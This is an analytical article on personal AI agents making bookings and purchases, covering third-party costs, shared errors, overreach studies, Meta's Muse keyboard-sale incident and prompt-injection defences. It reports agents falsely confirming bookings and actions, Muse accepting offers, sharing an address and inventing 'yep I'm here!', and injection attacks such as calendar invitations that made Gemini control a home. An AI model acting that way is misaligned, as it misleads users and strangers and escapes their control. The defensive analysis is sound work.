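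How much an empty table costs a restaurant depends on whether someone else wanted it. Oddle's *Singapore Reservation & Loyalty Industry Report 2025* argues that cancellations hardly ever reduce revenue, because the restaurant still had spare seats in 99.9% of cases. Both companies sell to restaurants, and Oddle's figure probably doesn't apply to the popular restaurants where people most want to use agents. If a full restaurant loses $100 on a no-show, adding that to *h* raises the expected loss of the booking from 7 cents to 27. The prompt then becomes worthwhile, provided the user would catch about 62% of the errors. But most of the benefit goes to the restaurant, and the user who has to read the prompt may not care about the restaurant's loss.

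Some of the most harmful behaviour involves no error. An agent looking for a Saturday table could hold three and let its user choose on the day. The user gains a choice at no charge, while two restaurants turn other diners away. If an agent does the same with specialist appointments, patients further down the waiting list wait longer. A deposit makes the user pay for unused bookings, but it also penalises someone who made one honest booking and then fell ill.

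Agents can also shut other people out before they book anything. In August 2026, Resy banned an entrepreneur whose agent had looked for a table at one Manhattan steakhouse "hundreds of times every hour of the day", as Jackson (2026) reports in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* New York has had rules since 2024 for companies that use bots to reserve sought-after tables, but how those rules apply to a diner's personal agent is less clear.

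Agents also take up staff time, which users don't see. Since November, Muse has been able to phone US businesses for paying subscribers. *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf* (Bell, 2026) lists scheduling appointments, making reservations and waiting on hold among its uses. Someone phoning for themselves might give up after three restaurants, but an agent can easily call ten. At two minutes a call, that is 20 minutes of staff time, or nearly $7 at $20 an hour, and nine of the ten restaurants get no customer for it. Chatbots also make long complaints quick to write. One restaurant executive described seven-paragraph emails, all in the same style, about having to wait for a table. A chatbot can produce these in seconds, but a manager still has to read them.

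Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, thinks agents could vastly increase demand on telephone lines. He adds that a customer might legitimately ask for an agent to call as a "reasonable adjustment", the term in British equality law for changes that give disabled people fair access to a service. A clinic that hangs up on every automated caller would save its receptionist some time but might shut out a patient who can't use the phone.

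Many businesses are refusing agents. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab block them from customer accounts, and Delta is stopping them from booking tickets, according to a summary of The Verge's reporting by Neely (2026), *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*. The retailer Williams Sonoma allows only its own agent on its site, according to KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* Some agents also trigger websites' fraud defences, and Neely expects this could lead to more "prove you are not a robot" screens for everyone, which would take up the time of people who have never used an agent.

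Such people's data may also end up in an agent. A friend who emails a dinner invitation exposes their address to the recipient's agent without being asked for consent. The UK's privacy regulator has raised the issue of information about people who don't use Muse, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026). The UK's competition regulator has confirmed that consumer law applies to personal agents, and it expects companies to explain the agents' limits and give customers meaningful control over their autonomy. Those duties mainly protect the agent's user and do little for the restaurant the agent contacts.

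The total burden is probably still small, though according to Business Quarter, nobody has published comprehensive figures for British hospitality. In a survey of more than 5,000 British consumers, 19% used AI tools to plan visits to pubs, bars and restaurants (Gover, 2026, *Almost one in five consumers use AI*), but planning a visit doesn't take up a table. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports near-zero use of agents on those three services. The burden seems to fall mainly on a few places where demand already exceeds supply, which may be why New York restaurateurs notice it so much.

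### When every agent makes the same mistake

If a million people use the same agent, a single fault can give all of them the same wrong booking. The agent might misread a popular booking site's new calendar, for instance, or rely on an airline's old refund policy. When people book for themselves, mistakes such as misreading a date or forgetting a guest are mostly unrelated to one another.

Suppose that agents make a million bookings a day with an error rate of 2%. If the errors are independent, there will be about 20,000 a day, nearly always between 19,700 and 20,300. Suppose instead that every error comes from a shared fault, which occurs on 2% of days and spoils every booking made on those days. The average is still 20,000 errors a day, but 98 days out of 100 have none and the other two have a million each.

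Real cases lie between these extremes. If *N* is the number of bookings and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors in any two of them, the standard deviation of the daily number of errors (a measure of how far it typically strays from the average) is

*√( N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ] )*.

This comes to 140 with no correlation and 14,000 with a correlation of 0.01. The expected loss per booking is the same in both cases, so the formula for *E* doesn't show whether mistakes happen steadily in small numbers or occasionally in large ones.

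In practice, each mistake is also worse when many happen at once, because *r* and *d* depend on how many other people are trying to fix the same thing. Three patients with wrong appointments can each phone the clinic and sort it out in two minutes. If 300 patients of the same clinic have wrong appointments on one morning, the calls take ten hours in total. Many callers won't get through before the cancellation deadline, and those who do may find no free slots left.

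Agents can also leave people without a booking when none of them makes an error. If they all watch for the same release of tables and pick the same top-rated restaurant, nearly all their users will miss out. When Barmann tried to book a newly reopened San Francisco restaurant as its reservations went live, a month of tables disappeared in about 90 seconds. He suspects that bots took many of them, though eager humans could perhaps have booked them just as fast.

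One advantage of shared errors is that a company can find and fix them centrally, which it can't do for a million people's separate slips of attention. If one user in a hundred would catch a fault, the chance that none of the first thousand users catches it is about 1 in 23,000. The company can then correct it for everybody at once and contact the people who already have a wrong booking while they can still cancel. To do this, the company needs a way for users to report errors and someone to compare the reports, and it has to release each new version to a few thousand people before the rest.

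## Mistakes, poor purchases and overreach

An agent can fail even when every website works and nobody is trying to trick it. It may report a booking it never made, cancel the wrong reservation, or buy a kettle when a better one is listed beside it. It may also overreach, which means taking an action that it is technically able to take but that the user's request did not cover. How often these things happen depends on the model and on what the booking system or shop lets the agent see.

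### Bookings that do not exist

The most useful figures from real use come from Polaris, an agent sold by Hippocratic AI that handles phone calls for healthcare providers. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of thousands of its scheduling interactions. Without a live check, Polaris falsely told the patient that it had booked an appointment in 0.49% of interactions, or about one in 200. With the check, the rate was 0.13%, or about one in 770. A slower check after the call caught the remaining false bookings within minutes, early enough for staff to ring the patient back.

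The company audited its own product. If the audit covered 5,000 interactions, a rate of 0.13% would mean six or seven calls, so the true rate could easily be half or twice that. The measure is also narrow, because a real appointment with the wrong doctor doesn't count as a false booking.

A model can produce the sentence "You're booked for Tuesday at 8:30" whether or not a booking exists. For the live check, a separate program looks up the patient's appointments in the clinic's scheduling system and compares them with what the agent has said. If the appointment is missing or the time differs, the agent can correct itself while the patient is still on the line.

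Most of the reliability seems to come from such checks. In a broader comparison of appointment booking, Mukherjee and colleagues report error rates of 23.1% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and 13.7% for their own main model working alone. The complete system, which adds more than thirty supervising models, had an error rate of 0.1%. But on automated phone menus, which a personal agent also has to get through when it phones an insurer, the error rate was 18% with or without the supervisors.

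A check against the booking system can't catch every mistake, though. If the patient says "Thursday" but the agent hears "Tuesday", then books and announces Tuesday, the record matches the announcement and the check passes. To catch this, someone has to compare the record with the original request. Polaris therefore reads names, dates and phone numbers back to the patient before saving them when it fills in forms.

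A personal agent usually can't query a clinic's scheduling system. The next best check is to open the user's list of appointments on the clinic's website after booking, or wait for the clinic's confirmation email, and compare the clinician, date, time and place with what the user asked for. The agent's own summary can't replace this check, because it comes from the same model that may have made the mistake.

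Another approach is to make false bookings harder to produce. *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, 2026) does this with CareConnect, a scheduling agent built on GPT-4o. Each free slot has an identifier tied to one doctor, so the agent can't combine one doctor's name with another doctor's slot. To move an appointment, it needs an identifier from the patient's own records, which it can't simply make up.

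CareConnect completed 91.8% of 680 simulated scenarios and failed about 56. Of the 680, 130 involved only requests for information and 150 tested safety rules, such as refusing to give a diagnosis, so 91.8% is not quite a booking success rate. The model is now old, and the same design could probably do better today.

### What stronger models still get wrong

Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PatientAgentBench*, compared ten more recent models on the same healthcare errands. The Amazon researchers gave each model 15 tools for tasks such as finding appointments and requesting prescription refills, and had it talk to a simulated patient in 1,200 scenarios. Two AI judges then read each conversation, along with the record of what the tools actually did, and scored it from 1 to 5, with 3 counting as a pass.

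Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each passed 98% of the time on workflow accuracy, while Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model, passed 58%. The Qwen model often reported that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had not used any tool. The strongest models almost never invented an action, but they sometimes misreported a real one. Some Claude-based agents repeatedly told a patient that an appointment was on July 2 when the tool had booked it for July 3.

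In other cases, the booking tool returned the closest free slot instead of the time the patient wanted, and the agent confirmed it without detecting the difference. Agents also booked the wrong type of visit, for example by putting a patient who had asked for a phone call into a queue for a video call. Checking against the booking system would catch the July error, but catching these two errors requires checking against the patient's request.

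A booking can also match the request and still be a bad idea. The models did worst on triage, here meaning asking about symptoms and judging how urgently the patient needs care. Pass rates ranged from 32% to 88%, and agents often treated a refill or a change of pharmacy as paperwork even when the patient had worsening symptoms. In real use, callers mention symptoms in 2.74% of Polaris's scheduling interactions. One caller described several recent falls, a blow to the head and severe weakness, and Polaris passed the call to staff instead of booking a routine visit. A personal agent that fills in a web form may never ask a question that would reveal such details.

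The two models that gave these scores, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also among the ten tested, and they finished first and second overall. Although the researchers hid the models' names from the judges, a model may still score its own style higher. However, the judges scored workflow accuracy 0.67 points lower on average than human clinicians did. Two-thirds of the scenarios were also deliberately complicated, so a healthy person who wants a check-up would probably get better results.

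Progress outside healthcare is harder to judge from the available scores. On tau-bench, a widely used test in which an agent handles customer requests, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. In late 2026, 13 newer models, none of them among the leading ones, averaged 65% on a selection of 87 retail tasks. The two retail scores don't show how much models have improved, because the tests used different sets of tasks and different simulated customers.

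### Cancelling the wrong reservation

Those 13 models were part of a larger study of what agents do when a request rests on a false assumption. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when the airline has two reservations under that name. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on 16 tasks of this kind, then the newest Claude and GPT models on some of them. The agent could search for records, open them and take one permanent action, such as cancelling, and the researchers varied only what the search showed.

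| What the search showed | 36 earlier models | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| One of two matches, with no hint of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

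The percentages give the share of runs in which the agent went ahead without asking. When the search showed a count of two, 23 of the 36 earlier models acted in more than half of their runs, compared with six when the search listed both records. Most could report the count correctly when asked about it separately, so they had the information but didn't use it. The newest models always opened the second record and then never acted.

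That is a large improvement, but it doesn't help with the second row of the table. An agent's choice can depend only on what it has seen. If every search returns the same results whether there is one reservation or two, the agent will cancel equally often in both cases, at least until it asks somebody. Zhao and colleagues prove this, and also that adding a warning to the agent's instructions can't fix it, because the warning reduces cancellations by the same amount in both cases.

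A warning had mixed effects even when the search gave a count. An instruction to act only within what the user's words authorise cut the earlier models' rate from 54% to 9%. But 16 of the 36 then rarely acted even when there was only one reservation, which would make them useless for the errand. Only seven acted when there was one reservation and stopped when there were two.

Users can also protect themselves a little by stating what they are taking for granted. In a second set of tasks, the user added a claim that the record contradicted, such as "Cancel the order for Wei Zhang. It has not shipped" when the order had shipped. The 27 earlier models that reliably acted when the claim was true went ahead in 28% of runs when it was false, compared with 67% when the user left the claim out.

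When users added the false claim "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva", the rate at which earlier models cancelled the wrong reservation rose from 65% to 78%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these models check claims about the record they are about to change, but accept claims about other records without checking. The newest models did not act on either kind of false claim.

Combining errands also made earlier models less careful. When the user asked for a clear cancellation and then an unclear one for Sophia Silva, 29 of the 36 models went ahead with the unclear cancellation in at least a third of runs, even though the search had listed both of her reservations. People often give a personal agent several jobs in one message, so this may matter more in daily life than the single request in the main test.

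### Saying so afterwards

Acting on a guess does less harm if the agent tells the user while there is still time to reverse the action. Zhao and colleagues build this into a general standard, under which an agent overreaches unless every assumption behind its action meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it is true, the user has settled it, or the agent discloses it while the action can still be undone.

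Few of the models met the last condition. The researchers gave 13 earlier models a version of the task in which they could undo the cancellation with a restore tool. Several that had been cautious acted more often. Twelve models acted when the search gave a count of two, and 11 of them mentioned the other reservation in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

An undo function can therefore make matters worse if it encourages an agent to guess without telling the user. In the expected-loss formula, the error rate rises while the user's chance of noticing an error stays low. An agent that cancels a flight should at least tell the user which reservation it cancelled and that another one also matched. The test didn't include the newest models, so it is unclear whether they are any better at disclosing their guesses.

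### When two customers share a name

The same problem can affect people who have never used an agent. In the retail test, Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the one asking for help. The shop's search tool returned only the first match. When that was the second customer's account, the agents changed it in about a quarter of conversations, for example by cancelling an order, and revealed some of that customer's data in more than 90%. Two of the newest models still changed the wrong account in about one in five conversations.

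Showing the agent both accounts reduced the wrong changes to about 5%, but agents still revealed the stranger's details in 30% to 40% of conversations. Partly hiding the addresses nearly ended the wrong changes, but agents then read out both street names so the customer could choose. The best solution was a search tool that required a street address and returned an account only if the address matched. If the customer was truthful and knew the address, agents could not reach the wrong account, and they completed 66.5% of the tasks, about the same as when there was only one customer.

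Only the shop can make this change. A user's agent can help by giving an order number or booking reference whenever it has one, because a name and postcode may not be enough.

### Poor purchases

An agent can also buy something that arrives on time, works and matches the request, but is a poor choice. The user may never notice, because the order confirmation doesn't show the better options that the agent passed over.

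Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied how AI agents choose products in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They built ACES, a simulated online shop where an agent looks at a page of products and picks one. Between runs they shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied their prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels, so that they could measure how much each feature affected the choice, separately from the product itself.

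A product's position on the page strongly affected the agents' choices, although it is no guide to quality. All the models in the original tests favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Agents also tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to choose those endorsed by the shop. Neither habit reliably serves the buyer, since a sponsored kettle may be the best one and a shop may endorse whatever earns it the most. The agents preferred lower prices and better ratings, as people do, but these factors influenced some models far more than others. Two people who make the same request to different agents could therefore end up with different kettles.

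Suppose a shop sells the same kettle in two listings, at $30 and $36, and an agent picks the more expensive one 10% of the time because of its position on the page. The average loss is 60 cents per purchase (the figures are illustrative). That is more than the 17 cents' worth of attention that an approval prompt takes, but the prompt would help only if it showed the main alternatives as well as the $36 listing.

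Allouah and colleagues found that newer models made fewer mistakes when one product was clearly the best. But a product's position in the listings still strongly affected whether the agent chose it, even when the agent received the listings as text with no page layout. Updating a model could also change which products it favoured.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) also found that agents' choices shifted substantially when they changed the prices, ratings and psychological nudges on a shopping site. Sellers can exploit this without breaking any rules. In the ACES shop, an agent working for a seller made small changes to product descriptions, and some products gained a much larger share of sales.

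Agents have had trouble with offers and bargaining too. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. Customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents haggled over consumer goods. Stronger models got better deals, but some buyers' agents went over budget or accepted unreasonable prices.

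All of these studies began with models from 2025, so the size of the effects could be quite different now. It would still be sensible to give an agent a maximum price and the features that matter, and to ask for a shortlist before an expensive purchase. For a $10 phone cable, the possible saving is too small to be worth the effort.

### The Muse keyboard sale

The best-known failure of a personal agent so far involved a poor deal, a false statement and a dispute over permission. In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle the inquiries. Robb told Sataua that he went into it "like a guinea pig".

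Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location. He had also chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could send replies without asking each time, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). He thought Muse would still ask before accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

The Guardian later spoke to the buyer, whom it calls Usman, and Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays the newspaper's account. Usman asked on a Saturday whether the keyboard was still available and immediately got the reply "Yep still available!" They agreed on a price, and Muse sent the address. Several hours later, Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and wrote that he was outside. Muse answered "yep I'm here!", but Robb wasn't home and didn't know anyone was coming.

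Usman waited for about 20 minutes and left. An hour later he received another message, an apology saying that the seller had "got tied up". Usman believed throughout that he was talking to Robb, who didn't write to him personally until a day later. Robb also says that Muse accepted lowball offers without asking him.

Accounts differ on how Robb found out. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, says that Muse told Robb afterwards, while the Guardian reports that he received no notice of the sale or the meeting. Both could be true if Muse mentioned it only after Usman had left. In both accounts, Robb had no chance to stop the visit.

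David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, first replied that Meta had investigated similar reports and consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission correctly. Meta then reviewed Robb's case with him. Robb learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing his address, and Singleton said the review had found "no breach of privacy controls". According to Robb, Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

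### Inside the permission, outside the request

Meta and Robb can both be largely right, because the permission covered a type of action and the request had a purpose. "Allow Always" let Muse send Marketplace messages. Robb wanted to sell a keyboard without having to answer every inquiry himself. A message can answer a question, accept a price, reveal an address or invite someone to a building. A program that checks only whether Muse may send messages treats all of these the same.

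| What Muse wrote | Did the standing permission cover it? | Did the request cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The keyboard is still available | Yes | Yes |
| It accepts a low offer | Yes, as a message | Robb says no |
| The pickup address | Yes, through the reply template | Disputed |
| "yep I'm here!" | Yes, as a message | No, and it was false |
| The seller "got tied up" | Yes, as a message | No, and it was false |

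The address is the hardest case. Meta's defence is fairly strong here, because someone who enters a pickup location presumably expects a buyer to receive it at some point, and a seller who wanted to approve each disclosure could have declined "Allow Always". But a seller might also expect to choose the buyer and the time first, and nothing in a prompt about sending messages would obviously suggest otherwise. Since nobody can take back an address once a stranger has it, a well-designed agent would ask before sharing it if the permission is ambiguous.

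Traditional agency law, which covers people who act for others, has a similar rule. Zhao and colleagues quote a 1958 summary of American law, under which an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction ordinarily has no authority to act on it. It is unclear whether courts would apply this rule to software, but it is a reasonable standard for designers.

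Arranging the visit made sense only if Robb would be at home. By the standard of Zhao and colleagues, Muse had to verify this, ask him, or tell him about the plan while he could still cancel it. On Robb's account it did none of these, so arranging the visit was overreach even if the address was fair to share.

The agent's "yep I'm here!" was an invention, much like a false booking confirmation. An agent that can't tell where its user is has no basis for such a reply, however wide its permissions are. The reply also kept Usman's family waiting outside, when an honest "I'm an AI agent and I'm checking with the seller" might have sent them home sooner.

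This is one incident among millions of Muse accounts, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen. It is also uncertain how easily a user can prevent a repeat. Sood reports that Robb told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him. According to *Muse Said He Was Home*, a post on the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, he also told Muse to stop sharing his address, but it shared the address again when he tested it with friends. No stronger source confirms the test, but the result would be plausible if the address was still in the reply template. Removing the address from the template, and from anywhere else Muse could read it, would be safer than telling Muse to keep it private.

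## Hidden instructions that hijack an agent

Usman, who came to buy the keyboard, sent Muse ordinary messages, but a hostile buyer could have used prompt injection to take control of the seller's agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a chat message, web page, email, product listing or calendar invitation, and the agent may obey them as if they came from its user.

### Why agents confuse information with instructions

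Conventional software can keep data and instructions apart. When a patient types a name into a well-built booking form, the database stores it as a name, whatever it contains, and never runs it as a command. A language model doesn't have this separation, because everything the agent reads joins the user's request in one text. The model has to work out from the content which sentences to act on. Designers can label the outside text and train the model to distrust it, which helps a lot, but the model can still misjudge a sentence.

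An agent has to follow some outside instructions to be useful. A clinic's page might ask new patients to choose a branch before choosing a date, and the clinic might email to ask for a reply by Friday to keep the slot. The agent has to follow both instructions to finish the errand, but it has to refuse an instruction to forward the user's insurance card to an unknown address. No formal feature distinguishes these instructions, so the agent has to judge what the user would want.

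An attacker needs only a user's email address to send them a message or an invitation with hidden instructions for their agent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report published in September 2026, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month of messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instruction and may carry it out. The attacker can send the same email to thousands of people without knowing anything else about them. If an agent starts a task whenever new mail arrives, the attacker doesn't have to wait for the user to ask for something.

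The user may never notice, because a hijacked agent can still deliver the summary. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for such weaknesses, says concealment is the finding that should worry developers most. The company has an interest in saying this because it sells monitoring tools, but the concern is reasonable. In the expected-loss formula, *d* is close to zero, and the harm is often a disclosure that nobody can undo.

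### The calendar invitations of 2025

In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair published *Invitation Is All You Need*, a study of Google's assistant Gemini. They sent a user Google Calendar invitations that contained hidden instructions. When the user later asked Gemini about upcoming events, it read the invitations and acted on the instructions. In a flat in Tel Aviv, Gemini switched off the lights, opened the shutters and turned on the boiler. In other versions of the attack, it deleted calendar events or started a video call.

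The researchers had reported the problem to Google that February. Google responded by requiring confirmation more often before sensitive actions, handling suspicious links more strictly, and using classifiers to look for injected instructions. It said no malicious hackers had used the attack. These measures made such attacks harder, but Gemini still had no certain way to tell an event's details from a command.

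The user had asked only about the calendar. The shutters opened because Gemini could also control the house.

### Access sets the worst case

An agent's honest mistakes usually stay close to the errand, such as booking a haircut for the wrong day or at the wrong salon. An attacker who takes over the agent will use whatever else it can reach, so the worst outcome is the most harmful action, or combination of actions, that its access allows. If an agent booking a haircut has full access to a mailbox and a card, the attacker can misuse both.

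The same dental booking can be a small risk or a very large one:

| | Narrow access | Broad access |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can read | A list of free mornings, the name of the insurance plan and the member number | The whole calendar, years of email and every site where the user is logged in |
| Where it can send information | The chosen clinic's booking page | Anyone with an email address, and any website |
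| What it can spend | One no-show fee, up to $50 | Anything up to the card's limit |
| Worst outcome of a hijack | A bad appointment and a $50 fee | Theft of private correspondence, fraudulent purchases and messages sent in the user's name |

If an agent has broad access, the damage can spread beyond the accounts the user connected. Many services reset passwords by emailing a link, so a thief who can read the mailbox may be able to get into other accounts, unless those accounts require a second proof of identity. Giving an agent access to a logged-in browser creates a similar problem. Browsers ordinarily stop a website from reading the user's bank page in another tab, but Forkast explains that an agent working across all the tabs removes that barrier.

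*This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published this autumn, describes how researchers got around the guardrails of an agent called Manus. In November, other researchers found a chain of flaws in Muse that a single malicious web page could exploit, according to *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The attacker's web page and the user's private chats were connected only because the same agent could reach both.

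The worst case is unlikely when an agent with broad access reads only its user's own notes, because attackers have few openings. An agent with narrow access that reads strangers' listings all day may fall for more attacks but lose almost nothing. Narrow access also makes an agent less useful, since one that can't read the inbox won't notice that the television's price has dropped or that the clinic has moved the appointment.

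### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its September card covers several tests of Fable 5.1, which differ in who attacks and how many tries they get:

| Test | Tries | Success without injection defences | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | Up to 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
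| Using a browser, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of tries, in 10 scenarios | None |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of tries, in 2 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, in 2 scenarios |
| Writing software, 40 scenarios, strongest attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of tries, in 38 scenarios | 12.80% of tries, in 36 scenarios |

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe public competitions in which people tried to hijack leading models. The benchmark comes from these competitions, and its scenarios include leaking private data and making unintended payments. The browser test, which is closest to a personal errand, used two defences: a filter that inspects incoming text for injected instructions and a classifier that can block the agent's actions.

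Progress against these attacks has been fast. In February, an attacker who tried once to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. Given 200 tries, the attacker succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards. In May, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of tries without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat, citing the model's card. The September browser test used different scenarios and attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model, so part of the later drop may be because the test was easier.

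No successes in 1,100 tries is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.3%, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to error-free bookings. That figure assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, and they may not. On the software tasks, an earlier version of Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 9.26% of tries against Fable 5.1. After Gray Swan trained it for longer on more varied attacks, it succeeded in 56.87% of tries on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, because the attacker practised on the test scenarios, which a real attacker could not do. But the success rate clearly depends on the attacker as well as the model.

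The Gray Swan benchmark also became harder between July and September. The Decoder reported in July that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In the September card, the figure for the same model is 4.8%. By then the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Anthropic had changed which of its filters were running.

Those filters can also make an agent easier to hijack. When one flags a request as possibly involving dangerous cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's product hands the request to an earlier model. In the browser test, earlier models handled about 16% of the attempts but accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks on them succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% when Fable 5.1 answered directly. On the software tasks, the strongest attacker succeeded only when an earlier model handled the request.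 An agent is therefore only as resistant to hijacking as the weakest model it may use, and the user probably won't know which model that is.

Other companies' models did worse on the benchmark. Attacks on the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 tries 9.2% of the time, and for most the rate was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison, though Gray Swan ran the tests. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 reported a robustness score against known attacks on connected accounts, which can't be compared with Anthropic's rates. Gray Swan has also tested models on 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions against comparing different companies' models on that test, partly because Gray Swan had trained the attacker against Claude.

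None of these figures is the rate for a Muse or Dots user, because both products add their own checks around the model and nobody knows how many hostile texts an ordinary user's agent reads in a year. *AgentCanary* (2026), a security test for agents, concludes that the main danger of these attacks is their persistence and scale, since even a moderate success rate adds up over many interactions. A rate of 0.1% is an average over many attacks, most of which fail. An attacker who finds one that works can send it to everyone with the same agent, and it will probably work on many of them.

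What an agent can access still matters more than which model it uses. Suppose one hostile text in a thousand succeeds, and a hijack costs the user $10,000 under broad access and $50 under narrow access. The expected loss per hostile text read is then $10 under broad access and 5 cents under narrow access. A better model would have to cut the success rate by a factor of 200 to achieve the same reduction. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the single-try rate fell from 0.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 0.1% for Fable 5.1, a factor of six.

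### Checking what comes in and what goes out

OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and Meta seems to agree, at least for now. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed Muse assuming the agent may be under attack. Meta offers up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful injection affecting one user. Muse's agent software runs in an isolated compartment and never sees the user's real passwords or access keys. This prevents an attacker from stealing those credentials, but a hijacked agent could still misuse the accounts they open, so Muse also needs Sentinel to check the agent's actions.

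A second model can make such a check by comparing each proposed action with the user's request. If the user asked for a dental appointment and the agent proposes to forward last month's email, the mismatch is obvious. The checker is hardest to fool if it sees only the request and the action, since the attacker's text then never reaches it. But it may then lack the information to judge. If the agent proposes to email an address that the clinic's website gave for new patients, the checker can't verify the address without reading the website, where an attacker's text might fool both models.

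Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both its input filter and its action classifier because they act at different points. The browser results support this, but on the software tasks the input filter alone still let through more than a fifth of the strongest attacker's otherwise successful attacks. The filter made no difference in the screen-operating test, where only two attacks had succeeded without it.

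Checking also takes time and computing power, and false alarms add up. If a checker wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions and an errand takes 30 of them, it will interrupt about one errand in four. It also can't help much when a harmful action fits the request. If an injected review steers the agent towards an overpriced dentist, the booking still matches the user's request for a dental appointment. A request such as "sort out my inbox" gives the checker almost nothing to compare an action with, since forwarding, replying and deleting could all be part of it.

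Ordinary software can enforce an allow-list of destinations without relying on any model's judgement. It refuses to send anything except to the addresses and websites on the list, so even a completely hijacked agent can't email a stranger. This causes almost no inconvenience for a repeat prescription from the usual pharmacy, but it is much more awkward for errands that involve finding somebody new. An agent that has to contact four unfamiliar clinics needs four additions to the list, and if it can make these additions itself, an attacker who hijacks it can make them too.

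An allow-list for outgoing data also has to be specific. Permission to use an email service lets the agent write to anyone who can receive email, and a marketplace carries messages from thieves as well as honest buyers. Even a carefully chosen recipient may pass the information on. In *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that delegates a trip to a travel company's agent, which sends the user's name and dates to a hotel's agent. The user typically knows only the first agent in the chain. The allow-list also doesn't stop a hijacked agent from deleting the calendar or cancelling a cardiology appointment at a clinic on the list.

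### Keeping untrusted text away from the part that acts

A more thorough defence is to split the agent in two. One part reads outside text but can't take any action. The other can act but never sees the outside text. For the dental booking, this might work as follows:

1. The acting part receives the user's request and plans the steps before anyone has read a web page.
2. The reading part opens the clinic's page and fills in a fixed form with the date, time, clinician and cancellation fee.
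3. Ordinary software checks that the date is a date and the fee is a number, and discards everything else.
4. The acting part chooses a slot from the completed form and books it.

A hidden instruction on the page might make the reading part enter the wrong fee, but it can't reach the part that can send email. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* stresses that this separation requires separate processes with different privileges, and that careful wording of the model's instructions can't achieve it. Akamai sells security services, but the point follows from how the models work, since a written warning is just more text for the model to weigh against the attacker's.

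This split makes the agent less flexible. If the clinic posts on its page that the branch is closed for repairs and patients should use another entrance, the form has no field for this and the user goes to the wrong door. Adding a "notes" field would fix the problem, but it would also let free text through again. Some errands depend almost entirely on free text, such as following the instructions in a letter from the school. The split also doesn't protect against false information. If an attacker can change the fee, the phone number or the clinic's rating, the acting part will use the false details and make a bad booking.

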